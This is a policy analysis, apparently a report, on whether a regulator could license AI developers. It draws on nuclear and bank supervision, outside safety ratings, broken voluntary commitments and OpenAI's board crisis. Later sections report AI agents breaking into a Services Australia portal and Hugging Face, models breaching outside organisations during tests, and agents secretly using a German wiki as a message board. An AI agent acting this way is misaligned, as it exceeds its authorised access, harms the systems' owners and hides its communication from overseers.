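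The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery. By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in repairs, preparations and replacement electricity. As a condition of restarting, the company had to pay for an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years. The NRC reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations, and in 2009 was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the problems that led to the corrosion.

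For those two years, permission to run a reactor depended partly on a judgement about the operator's culture, although no regulation set a standard for it. The NRC's position was unusually strong because the plant was already closed and the damage was undeniable. Its position had been much weaker in the autumn of 2001. Officials suspected the tubes were cracked and drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but they believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by closing the plant and inspecting the reactor. They dropped the order when FirstEnergy agreed to shut down in February instead of at the end of March.

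In its first 28 years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered only one operating plant to shut down. It issued that order to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after inspectors found control room staff asleep on duty. Officials could prove what the staff had done and did not have to show that the reactor was damaged.

The surveys at Davis-Besse did not need to be as conclusive, because inspectors used them to decide where to look next. The 2003 results came too late to show whether a survey in 1999 would have warned of the corrosion. Staff who were afraid to report a fault to their managers might also have been afraid to answer a survey honestly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group that often criticises the NRC, blames severe safety problems at Davis-Besse and the Millstone plant in Connecticut on managers ignoring workers or retaliating against them.

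### Better inspections, but no binding rule

After Davis-Besse, the NRC told inspectors to review all of an operator's reports on plant conditions, analyse trends and check the previous five years for recurring problems. The GAO estimated that the new checks on operators' repair programmes and reactor lids would take at least 200 extra hours of inspection per reactor each year. The GAO still thought the NRC was measuring only the results of managers' commitment to safety, so inspectors might not notice a decline in that commitment until the plant had broken a rule.

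The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its oversight of reactors in 2006 to address safety culture more fully, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* web page. By 2011 that oversight used 13 components of safety culture. At four workshops between December 2011 and January 2013, NRC staff and the industry agreed on common terms for describing safety culture. Common terms should help two inspectors classify the same neglected repair in the same way, although they could still disagree about how serious it is.

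The NRC put its 2011 definition and traits of safety culture in a policy statement, not in binding regulations. The statement sets out what the NRC expects of companies, but the NRC cannot punish them for falling short of it. The NRC considered this a more effective way to involve the industry than writing a rule. The policy also had to cover hospitals, industrial radiographers and power plants, and detailed requirements that suited one might not suit another.

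The NRC also said it would monitor what organisations do but "will not monitor or trend values". It left that to companies, and noted that it had not developed the nine traits for use in inspections. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the NRC had declared a good safety culture important for public health without taking steps to require one.

A rule requiring all nine traits would be hard to enforce. An inspector would struggle to prove that a company lacked trust and respect, and the company could reasonably ask how much it needed. But a regulator could require the assessment without setting a pass mark. It could require every operator to pay for an independent review every few years, share the full results with the regulator and respond to any criticisms. An inspector could easily check compliance with these requirements, most of which the NRC had already imposed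 on FirstEnergy. The EU's voluntary code for AI models likewise suggests staff surveys.

### What an AI regulator would need first

An AI regulator could not reliably assess safety culture until it had records of how a developer responds to small problems. The state laws on frontier AI require developers to report serious incidents, but not problems as minor as a clogged filter at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a monitoring system that staff switched off for an afternoon, a safety test run on the wrong version of a model, or an alert that somebody closed without investigating.

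The regulator could require developers to log such events and keep the logs for several years. Inspectors could then use measures like those NRC officials discussed in 2003, including how often a problem returns, how long a correction takes and how many temporary fixes are in place. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, restarted the same failed monitoring system 28 times without looking for the cause, an inspector could establish this without knowing whether the model being monitored is dangerous.

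The inspector would also have to record such findings even when each one looked minor. When the NRC introduced its colour ratings in 2000, it restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. The leaks at Davis-Besse were within the permitted limit, so inspectors stopped reporting them. The limits for AI models are probably less certain than those for reactors, so ignoring everything below them is riskier.

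Staff surveys would be quick to introduce. An independent organisation could ask the same questions at every developer each year and send the results for each department directly to the regulator. This could avoid the delay the NRC faced when FirstEnergy ran its own survey in November 2003 and shared the detailed results only in the final stages of the main inspection.

Small teams would make the results harder to interpret. If Larkfield has 30 people working on safety, the result would move by ten percentage points if three of them changed their answers, and managers might guess who the three were. Employees would also have a reason to give favourable answers if the firm could lose its licence, and they could lose their jobs, over a bad result. A regulator would probably learn more if a poor survey led to interviews and an inspection, as happened at Davis-Besse, than if it based decisions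 on the score.

Resident inspectors could compare the logs and surveys with what they saw on site. With so few developers to cover, a government could afford more than the one or two inspectors that American nuclear plants usually have. But Davis-Besse had two, and they missed the corrosion even though evidence of it was available to them. They needed more time, training in what the signs meant, and an easy way to consult specialists.

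The NRC had knowledge that its inspectors lacked. It had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and an industry study in 1987 found that the acid could corrode steel at up to four inches a year. The regional inspector who oversaw the plant's shutdown in 2000 had not heard of the NRC's own warnings about this. An AI regulator would start out knowing far less about which small faults lead to large ones, so it would have to collect examples from every developer and make sure its inspectors read them.

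## Whether outsiders can rate AI developers' governance

Several groups already rate AI developers without any legal power to see their internal records. Governance makes up a small part of most of their scores, and they judge it mainly from what companies publish or volunteer. The ratings could help a licensing authority decide what to ask, but they would be weak grounds for refusing a licence.

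### How the ratings work

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose. Stein-Perlman (2025) ran a fourth rating, AI Lab Watch, on his own.

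| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | One person |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports and a company survey | Safety frameworks only | Reports by the companies, or by the researchers if a company does not send one | Public information |
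| Weights | Six equal domains; experts choose the weights within each | 65 criteria with fixed weights, in four equal groups | 100 indicators, one point each | His own judgement |
| Latest edition | July 2026 | Updated July 2026; the scores below are from the 2025 paper | December 2025 | Not maintained since September 2025 |
| Some results | Anthropic 2.66 out of 4.3, Mistral 0.33 | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 | Google DeepMind 20%, Meta 5% |

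For the AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute staff collect the evidence, and each expert gives letter grades in the domains they know. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. SaferAI gives 0% for a practice that a company's framework does not mention and 100% for an exemplary account of it. A firm promise to do something scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" it. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is.

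The Transparency Index measures only disclosure. A company earns a point for publishing how much water it used to train a model, whatever the amount. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in 2025, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy.

Stein-Perlman called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he saw the scorecard site mostly as a collection of information. Stelling and colleagues also cite two academic papers, one by Alaga and colleagues and one by Titus, that propose criteria for grading safety frameworks but do not apply them to any company.

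### OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index

OpenAI's result shows how the experts grade a company. The table's last column regroups the index's 37 indicators into governance, how companies test their models, how the models and their safeguards perform, and "Other". This last group covers matters such as safety research, published commitments and political lobbying.

| Domain | OpenAI's grade | Main evidence | Indicators by subject |
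|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | Tests for many risks, but completed outside testing only after broad internal use | 6 testing |
| Current harms | C | Good benchmark scores, but faces a lawsuit over a user's suicide | 8 performance, 1 other |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | Has a framework, but leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group | 1 governance, 2 testing, 1 other |
| Existential safety | D+ | Has a research record, but no explicit safety strategy | 4 other |
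| Governance and accountability | C | Publishes a whistleblowing policy, but has a mixed record with dissenters | 4 governance |
| Information sharing | B- | Publishes how its models should behave, but not the standing instructions it gives them | 10 other |

These letter grades average 2.1, slightly below OpenAI's published score of 2.28, apparently because the institute rounds each average down to a letter grade. An overall C+ requires 2.3. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

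The governance grade covers four indicators, including whether the company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit and whether its whistleblowing policy is public. OpenAI has published its policy.

The third is the quality of that policy, which the institute's staff scored on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. OpenAI averaged 5.4. It got full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. It got zero on appeals against the outcome of an investigation and on all five points about whether the company checks that the system works.

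The fourth indicator is how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The experts thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy, and cited its alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. The institute does not publish separate grades for the four indicators, so outsiders cannot tell how much this counted against OpenAI.

### Keeping only the governance indicators

Only five of the 37 indicators concern how a company is directed and checked. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, those five would account for about 21% of the overall score. SaferAI gives governance a quarter of its total score. Only a few of the Transparency Index's 100 points concern governance, such as those for publishing an organisation chart and protecting whistleblowers.

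The next table shows how the five developers in both of the first two ratings score on governance alone. For the AI Safety Index, it uses only the governance domain, because the institute does not publish a separate grade for the fifth indicator. The SaferAI scores come from the 2025 paper.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, governance | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance |
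|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | F | 16% | 16% |

The AI Safety Index ranks companies in the same order on governance as it does overall. This may be because well-governed developers also test their models more carefully, or because experts who think well of a company mark it up in every domain. In SaferAI's ratings, the two orders differ considerably. Google DeepMind is fifth of the twelve companies overall but tenth on governance. SaferAI's overall score could therefore mislead a regulator that wanted to judge governance alone.

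Neither rating would replace a fit-and-proper test. None of the institute's five governance indicators directly measures whether a chief executive has misled a regulator or whether the directors are competent.

### How far the raters agree

Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two of the five companies for governance, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. SaferAI's scores for xAI and Meta differ by only one percentage point, so its order for those two means little. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this closely about 18% of the time.

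The ratings partly measure different things. The institute's governance domain covers legal structure and whistleblowing, while SaferAI looks at who makes decisions, who audits them and what the board does. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind overall, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, and they give a similar reason for the difference. The explanation is reasonable, but a regulator would still have to decide which features of governance matter for a licence.

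When the ratings do agree, they may be based on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and research when it assesses safety frameworks, although its own experts choose the grades. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

It is harder to tell whether experts working on the same index agree, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If four experts graded a domain and their grades typically differed from the average by one full letter, the average would have a standard error of half a letter, more than the gap between OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C- for governance. Economists could measure disagreement between state and federal bank examiners because they had both sets of ratings. The institute could allow the same check by publishing its experts' grades without their names.

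SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the published figures also don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first. But they give quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, which lets a company or regulator challenge any of them.

### Published policies and actual practice

Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A developer can therefore score well even if it sets a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model or promises an audit by someone who lacks the expertise to do it.

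xAI scored well for naming people responsible for its risks, but this was poor evidence that anybody was doing the work. In July 2025 SaferAI gave it 75% for naming a person responsible for each major risk and OpenAI only 10%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). A year later the institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, though the company might have changed in the meantime.

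A new document can also change a score quickly. SaferAI's score for how well xAI identifies risks was 5% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and 22% in the later paper. Between the two, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version.

If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, copied its competitors' best-scoring clause on each of the 29 whistleblowing points and published the result, its policy would score about 7.8 out of 10. The highest real score is Anthropic's 5.7. A lawyer could probably write the policy in a week. Even with that policy, Larkfield's risk officer might still be missing from the records of two training runs, and its incident register might still have no entries after March.

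The institute's experts try to consider companies' conduct as well as their written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored a respectable 4.7, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. They could do this only because the case had become public, so a company that kept such a case secret would keep the higher grade. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already complained of a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they did.

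Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. Google does not publish a full whistleblowing policy, but it described its policy in the institute's survey and scored 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI. A company with an equally good unpublished policy could have scored close to zero if it had ignored the survey. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and corresponded with the researchers scored considerably higher.

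### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute organised the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. One indicator in the information domain is whether a company has endorsed this statement, though a well-governed developer could oppose the ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If the experts weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, each could add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+.

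Donors may also have a stake in the ratings. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but xAI's failing grade suggests that the donation did not lead to favourable treatment.

SaferAI helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework. G42 then came third of the twelve companies overall and second on governance, ahead of OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, but a regulator should not rely on a score from a body that helped write the document it scored.

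Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the team had finalised the scores before then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. This seems a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest.

### The grades before the incidents of 2026

Cumming (2025) announced the last AI Safety Index before the summer of 2026 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, published on 2 December 2025. Of the eight companies covered, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or D-.

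In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. No comparable break-in by the other six developers' models had come to light by late November. The grades were therefore higher for the two developers with known incidents than for the six without, when they should have been lower.

If such incidents had occurred at two of the eight companies at random, the chance that those two would be the ones with the highest grades would have been 1 in 28, or about 4%. The overlap may have arisen because Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the most capable models, tested them more often on cyberattacks, and were more willing to look for failures and disclose them, rather than because good grades make accidents more likely.

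Eight companies are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. One undisclosed break-in at another company would change the result, and so would a broader definition of a serious incident. The institute's experts also criticised xAI, which had a D in December, over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of minors. If that counted as a serious incident, a company with a low grade would have had one too.

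### What a regulator could see

Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index did not answer its survey. In 2025, 30% of the companies that the Transparency Index team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A regulator with legal powers could require answers and punish false ones.

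The regulator could also verify the companies' answers. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, but the raters cannot tell whether the companies do not measure this or do not publish the results. An examiner could ask for the register of complaints, check how long each took to resolve and interview the people who made them. If a framework named someone responsible for biological risks, the examiner could ask that person what, if anything, they had stopped.

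The institute also cannot assess how much developers invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. An examiner could read the security budget, the results of test break-ins and the list of unfixed weaknesses. Board minutes would show whether directors had seen that list before they approved a release.

Examiners could have access and still not understand what they saw, as happened with the inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. SaferAI's criteria would at least give them questions to start from. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best governance commitments from all twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance, while the median company scores 20%. Seven frameworks score zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic's describes a post similar to an executive risk officer. A regulator could require internal audit and a risk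 officer without first deciding which developer is best governed.

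## Whether broken safety commitments show a developer to be unfit

Bank regulators consider an applicant's past conduct, including in other industries. AI developers have little history under regulation, but since 2023 they have made many public safety promises that no law required. ARI argues that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments. That description could cover promises a company broke, kept late or only in part, or openly withdrew, and a regulator should treat these cases differently.

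### Scores on the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit for what could be confirmed from public information. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60%.

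A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, but some of them may have had good security and published nothing about it. The researchers also found much of the commitments' wording too vague to establish what a company had to do, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of whether they keep their commitments, which a regulator would have to determine by looking at individual cases.

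### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do, but gave no figure.

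The wording of OpenAI's promise makes a breach hard to prove. The promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years ending in July 2027. If its computing power has grown tenfold since then, that fifth is 2% of the current total. In October 2026 OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, received a low double-digit percentage of its computing power, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

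If that is right, OpenAI may by now have provided more than it promised. But the team apparently did not get the computing power when it needed it, and outsiders cannot check what OpenAI counts as alignment. The case looks most like late or partial compliance. OpenAI's records of how it allocated computing power could settle the question.

### Late documents from Google and xAI

The White House commitments included publishing a safety report for every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying users on 25 March 2025 and 22 days later published a model card, which is a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Google explained that it considered the release experimental. The commitment makes no exception for experimental releases, but it doesn't specify when the report must be published.

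At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and 14 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was meeting them.

xAI published a draft framework on the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI promised a final version within three months. It published the final version on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline, and apparently never explained the delay. In July it had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, with only the draft in place. xAI has more to answer for than Google, because it missed a clear date that it had chosen itself.

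### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

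Anthropic published the revised policy with its reasons, and earlier versions had allowed the board to approve changes. In a 2024 version, Anthropic had warned that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. There is no public evidence that it kept training a model when the old policy required it to stop. But a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic dropped its pledge when competition was intense.

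The Seoul commitments complicate this defence. Anthropic and the other signatories promised governments not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds each company chose. Anthropic could not change this joint promise by itself, though it was free to rewrite its own policy. The rewritten policy may now conflict with the promise, depending on how Anthropic sets its thresholds.

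Timing also matters. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has promised not to release any model that can break into hospital networks. If it drops the promise a year before it has such a model, customers and officials have time to object. An equally public announcement the day after a model fails the test would be much less reassuring. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model to which the standard applied. It recorded the change in a public log, but an examiner would still want to know whether the company could have met the old standard.

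### Meta's record

Meta published its safety framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and was one of the six companies that scored at least 60% on the White House commitments. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. People can criticise that refusal, but it did not break a commitment, because Meta had not agreed to the Code.

A bank regulator would probably be more interested in Meta's record on privacy. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission that it had violated a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over personal data. The order was legally binding, and Mark Zuckerberg ran the company throughout. A regulator applying a test modelled on the FCA's would consider this record, which a review of AI commitments alone would leave out.

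### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. That could violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

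OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had set out this reading of the framework before the complaint, in the safety report it published with the model.

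No court appears to have ruled on the allegation, so a regulator should not treat it as a proven breach. But the regulator should not let a developer benefit indefinitely from its own unclear drafting. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A licensing authority could interpret safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

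### Candour after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct most of what happened next. The account of a meeting in early September comes from *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by Head Topics, a less reliable source that reposts news stories.

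| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| Early September | Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email |
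| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to tell the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He called this "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. In OpenAI's favour, it eventually volunteered the information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, acknowledged that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

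The content of the email may matter more than the delay. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better. The apology also listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia, according to the long extract in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

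OpenAI may have learned more in the 18 days between the two statements. An examiner could check this by reading the notes of its review from before 10 September. If the person who approved the email already knew about the credentials, an examiner applying a fitness test would treat that very seriously, as the tribunal treated Jes Staley's letter. The examiner would also ask whether Altman knew of the breach when he met Marles. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it about three weeks earlier, but no public evidence shows they had told him.

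A second incident makes the delay look less like an isolated mistake. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board earlier in the year, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. On 5 September, after a Reuters investigation, OpenAI acknowledged the incident and agreed that more transparency was necessary (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It also promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). By then its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 24 days, and OpenAI had still not contacted Services Australia.

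The official review has not settled whether the delay was careless or deliberate. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him as calling the direct implications of the breach "minor". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach was illegal. Head Topics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

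Kwon said OpenAI would now notify an affected organisation even before it fully understood what had happened, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. Australian officials have to take both companies' word for much of this, because they have no right to inspect the records.

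### Whether voluntary conduct is a fair sample

The case for counting this record is that it shows how developers behave when nobody can compel them. A regulator needs to know this because its supervisors could not check everything. The first licence applicants would also have almost no record of complying with AI law, so a regulator that ignored their voluntary promises would have much less to judge them on.

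The known cases of broken commitments are a skewed sample, however. Outsiders can easily see whether a company published a document on time, but they can rarely see whether it protected its models or gave its safety team enough computing power, so many of the known cases involve late documents. A company that makes precise promises also gives critics more to check than one that makes vague promises or none.

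The strongest objection is that punishing broken promises would discourage companies from making them. Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 million in goodwill from promising to publish every safety report within 30 days, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miss a deadline. If the resulting licensing problems would cost it $200 million, the expected cost is $20 million, and it will not make the promise. Such a rule would also count Anthropic's pledge to pause against it, but would not penalise a competitor that had never promised to pause.

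Supporters can reply that a licensing law would replace many voluntary promises with duties that apply to everyone. But companies often try out a practice before legislators require it. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily for about two years before California made them compulsory, and legislators might have known less about what to require if the companies had been afraid to publish them.

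A regulator could avoid much of the problem by penalising developers for concealing a missed promise rather than for missing it. The developer in the example could then miss its deadline, disclose this and keep its licence. Australia seems to be moving in this direction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review recommended the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The regulator would still have to act when a company announced repeated serious failures, because disclosing them would not make the company safe.

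It would also be unfair to judge old promises by a standard that nobody had announced. OpenAI might have worded its computing pledge more carefully in 2023 if it had expected a licensing authority to read it. This does not excuse false statements, because companies already knew it was wrong to make them.

### Applying the bank regulators' factors

The table applies the FCA's factors for judging past breaches, along with candour, to six of these cases.

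| Case | Seriousness | When | Candour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Potentially high, because it affected research on controlling advanced AI | 2023–24 | Weak: no published figure for what the team received | Says alignment now gets a low double-digit percentage |
| Google's model card | Low | Spring 2025 | Fair: gave its reason | Published the card after 22 days |
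| xAI's framework | Moderate, because it released Grok 4 in the meantime | May to August 2025 | Weak: apparently no explanation | Published the final version |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | High, because it removed a major limit | February 2026 | Good: published the change and its reasons | Not a breach of the policy, but it has not restored the pledge |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Moderate, if the allegation is right | February 2026 | Fair: published its reading at release | No known change to the disputed wording |
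| OpenAI's Medicare notice | Low direct harm, but potentially high if the email was knowingly false | August to September 2026 | Weak at first, with two inconsistent statements | Apologised and reported a later hack within 48 hours |

The public evidence would not justify refusing a licence in any of these cases. The Medicare notice comes closest, because it is recent, involves a government and includes a statement that OpenAI later contradicted. The regulator should demand the records. If they showed an honest mistake, it could make prompt notification a condition of the licence and check whether OpenAI complied.

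Even a proven breach by the company would not show which of its managers was unfit. The public record does not establish who turned down the alignment team's requests for computers, or who decided to send the Medicare notice to a general inbox. A regulator could require each developer to name a senior manager for every safety commitment, much as British banks must state what each senior manager is responsible for, so that it knows whom to question when the company fails to meet a commitment.

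## Whether the boards and owners of AI developers could pass a bank's tests

The five best-known American developers would probably all have to change something to pass bank regulators' tests for boards and owners. Founder control would not by itself disqualify any of them, because a regulator can approve a controlling shareholder. It is harder to tell whether a board could really act against its chief executive, as OpenAI's tried to do in 2023.

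### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and its first duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Three of the six directors were insiders: the chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

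By Saturday investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Brockman, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman returned on 22 November under a new three-member board that included one member of the old board. He regained his board seat in March 2024.

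On paper the old board had passed the test of independence, because no shareholder could outvote it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Fortune that the board's charter had conflicted with investors' interests, and the investors had prevailed. The staff mattered just as much. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial interest as well as loyalty. The directors also weakened their own position by giving few reasons in public and going through two interim chief executives in three days.

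Percentage thresholds for share purchases would have missed Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, because Microsoft had no votes on the nonprofit's board. The broader American test, which covers anyone with the power to direct a bank's management or policies, might have caught it, since Microsoft supplied the computers OpenAI depended on and could offer jobs to its whole staff. A regulator of AI developers would therefore have to read their main contracts as well as their share registers.

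A regulator might also have slowed Altman's return. Under rules like Britain's, he would have needed approval, and officials would probably have asked to see the old board's evidence first.

### What Musk v. OpenAI put on record

OpenAI hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 it published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Much more came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and accused Altman of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit.

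In a deposition for the case, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. But much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved. A bank regulator would treat such a memo as a reason to interview witnesses and read the emails, not as proof.

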